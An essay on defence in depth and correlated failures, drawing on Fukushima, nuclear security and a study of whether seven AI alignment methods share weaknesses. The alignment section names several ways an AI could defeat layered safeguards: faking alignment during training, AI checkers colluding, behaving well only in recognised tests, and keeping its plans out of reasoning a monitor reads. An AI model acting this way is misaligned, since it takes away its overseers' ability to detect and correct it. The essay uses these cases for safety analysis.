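An attacker would have deliberately targeted the basements that the tsunami happened to flood at Fukushima. The beta-factor model assumes that a fixed fraction of failures, β, have a shared cause, which is reasonable for storms and worn parts. But if one administrator's account can switch off all four layers, an attacker who knows this will always target that account. The chance that all four layers fail is then close to the chance that the attacker can get the account, whether β estimated from accident records is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

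Nuclear security has a shared dependence of this sort built in. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around a site aren't independent layers, because each only detects or delays intruders and is useless without a response. In the earlier path analysis, guards won 85 per cent of the fights they reached in time, so more fences and sensors could not have raised that site's score above 0.85. An attacker who could keep the guards in their barracks would have reduced it to zero.

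Attackers can also learn between attempts. A lock with four dials of ten digits each may take a thief 10,000 tries if it gives no sign until all four are right, but at most 40 if each dial clicks at the right digit. With eight dials, the figures are 100 million and 80. Layers placed one behind another often resemble the lock that clicks, because an attacker who gets past the first layer can see that the attack worked and start on the second.

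This kind of learning therefore makes extra layers far less valuable than the multiplication implies. Their remaining value depends on whether the defender notices failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of beating a layer, and an attacker who beats a layer stays past it. Suppose also that each failed attempt has a one in 20 chance of exposing the attacker, whom the defender then shuts out for good. The attacker gets through one layer 69 per cent of the time, four layers 23 per cent, and eight layers 5 per cent.

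Better detection would do more than the four extra layers. If each failed attempt had a one in five chance of exposing the attacker, only 1.6 per cent of attackers would get through four layers. With no detection, a patient attacker eventually gets through any number of layers.

These figures assume that the defender can lock the attacker out. A state that loses one way in may have others, and a person banned by a company can often open another account. In both cases, the attacker can still use what they learned from earlier attempts.

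### Whether alignment methods fail together

Dung and Mai ask whether seven methods of aligning a model would fail under the same conditions. They consider seven such conditions:

- The method costs so much that developers won't use it.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- AI systems that are supposed to check one another collude.
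- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work turns out not to be much easier than doing it.
- The model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training.

The table gives the number of these conditions to which they judge each method vulnerable.

| Method | How it works | Vulnerable to |
|---|---|---|
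| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 of 7 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a human picks the winner | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
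| Scientist AI | A system only explains and predicts, and has no goals of its own | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already build models, but they have almost the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to the same six conditions, so on this analysis a developer who adds one to the other gains little protection against any of them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but one of them is cost, and they give no protection if developers can't afford to use them.

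Dung and Mai see most promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because their table shows that the two have largely different weaknesses. But both methods, like all the others in the study except Scientist AI, are vulnerable to a model that learns dangerous lessons from its training. This shared weakness is the study's closest parallel to the flooded basements at Fukushima, and a method without it would be the most valuable addition.

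The study is a theoretical analysis that its authors call "highly exploratory and uncertain", and parts of it are inconsistent. For instance, they list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table but write in the text that it may be prone to both. More importantly, the entries record whether a method could fail under a condition, not how often it would. Two methods that are both vulnerable to deception might still catch different deceptive models. The table therefore shows where to look for shared failures but can't give a value for β.

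Dung and Mai call for experiments to find out whether safeguards fail independently. Testers could run the same 1,000 harmful requests separately against two safeguards meant to block them. If each safeguard misses 100 and the failures are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same requests. If both miss 40, the pair fails four times as often as it would if the failures were independent. But the result applies only to the requests that testers thought of, and an attacker will look for ones that both safeguards miss.

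The study also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which developers usually count as further layers. Adding them should help, because they work differently from training. But a model that can hide its intentions might get through alignment training, behave well in a test it recognises, and keep its plans out of the reasoning that a monitor reads. That one ability would then weaken three layers that seem independent. A monitor built from the same model it watches could also share that model's blind spots.

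### Complacency and complexity

People who know there are other layers may take less care of their own. A report quoted by Business Standard found that TEPCO had relied on a belief, "reinforced over many decades" in Japan, that robust plant design was enough protection. The unrepaired equipment at Y-12 before the 2012 break-in may be another example.

Complacency is a real effect, but it has to be large before it cancels the benefit of extra layers. If the staff responsible for four independent layers all relax, so that each layer fails one time in five instead of one in ten, the four fail together 16 times as often, but still only once in 625. Each would have to fail nearly one time in three before the four were no better than two layers that each fail one time in ten. Complacency does the most damage when it also creates a shared cause of failure, for example when the same manager stops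 paying for maintenance on every layer.

The IAEA had anticipated the problem in 1996. Its guidance says that having several layers doesn't justify running a plant without one of them, that accident management plans don't excuse design faults, and that operators must still look for the root cause of every incident. A near miss that the third layer caught is easy to record as a success, but it also shows that the first two layers failed.

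Extra layers also make a system more complicated, and they can interfere with one another. Unit 1 at Fukushima had an isolation condenser, which could cool the reactor without pumps by passing its steam through a tank of water. When the flood cut the power, a fail-safe control closed the condenser's valves, according to the National Research Council. One safety feature had disabled another, and Unit 1 lost essentially all its cooling. The operators had no working instruments and at first assumed the condenser was still running.

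Supporters of defence in depth reply that the accident discredited how the concept had been applied, not the concept itself. According to the IAEA findings reproduced in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the concept "remains valid" but needs more independence, diversity and protection against hazards at every level. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017) go further in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* and say that the accident confirmed the concept's merits. They work for EDF, the French power company, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

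This reply is a little too convenient, because if people credit the concept whenever the layers hold and blame the implementation whenever they don't, no accident could count against the concept. The other plants on the coast are better evidence, because there the limit turned out to be wrong and something else still worked. They support having layers that need different things to function much more than they support having many layers. Fukushima Daiichi had 12 working generators before the wave arrived, and the one that mattered was the least like the others.
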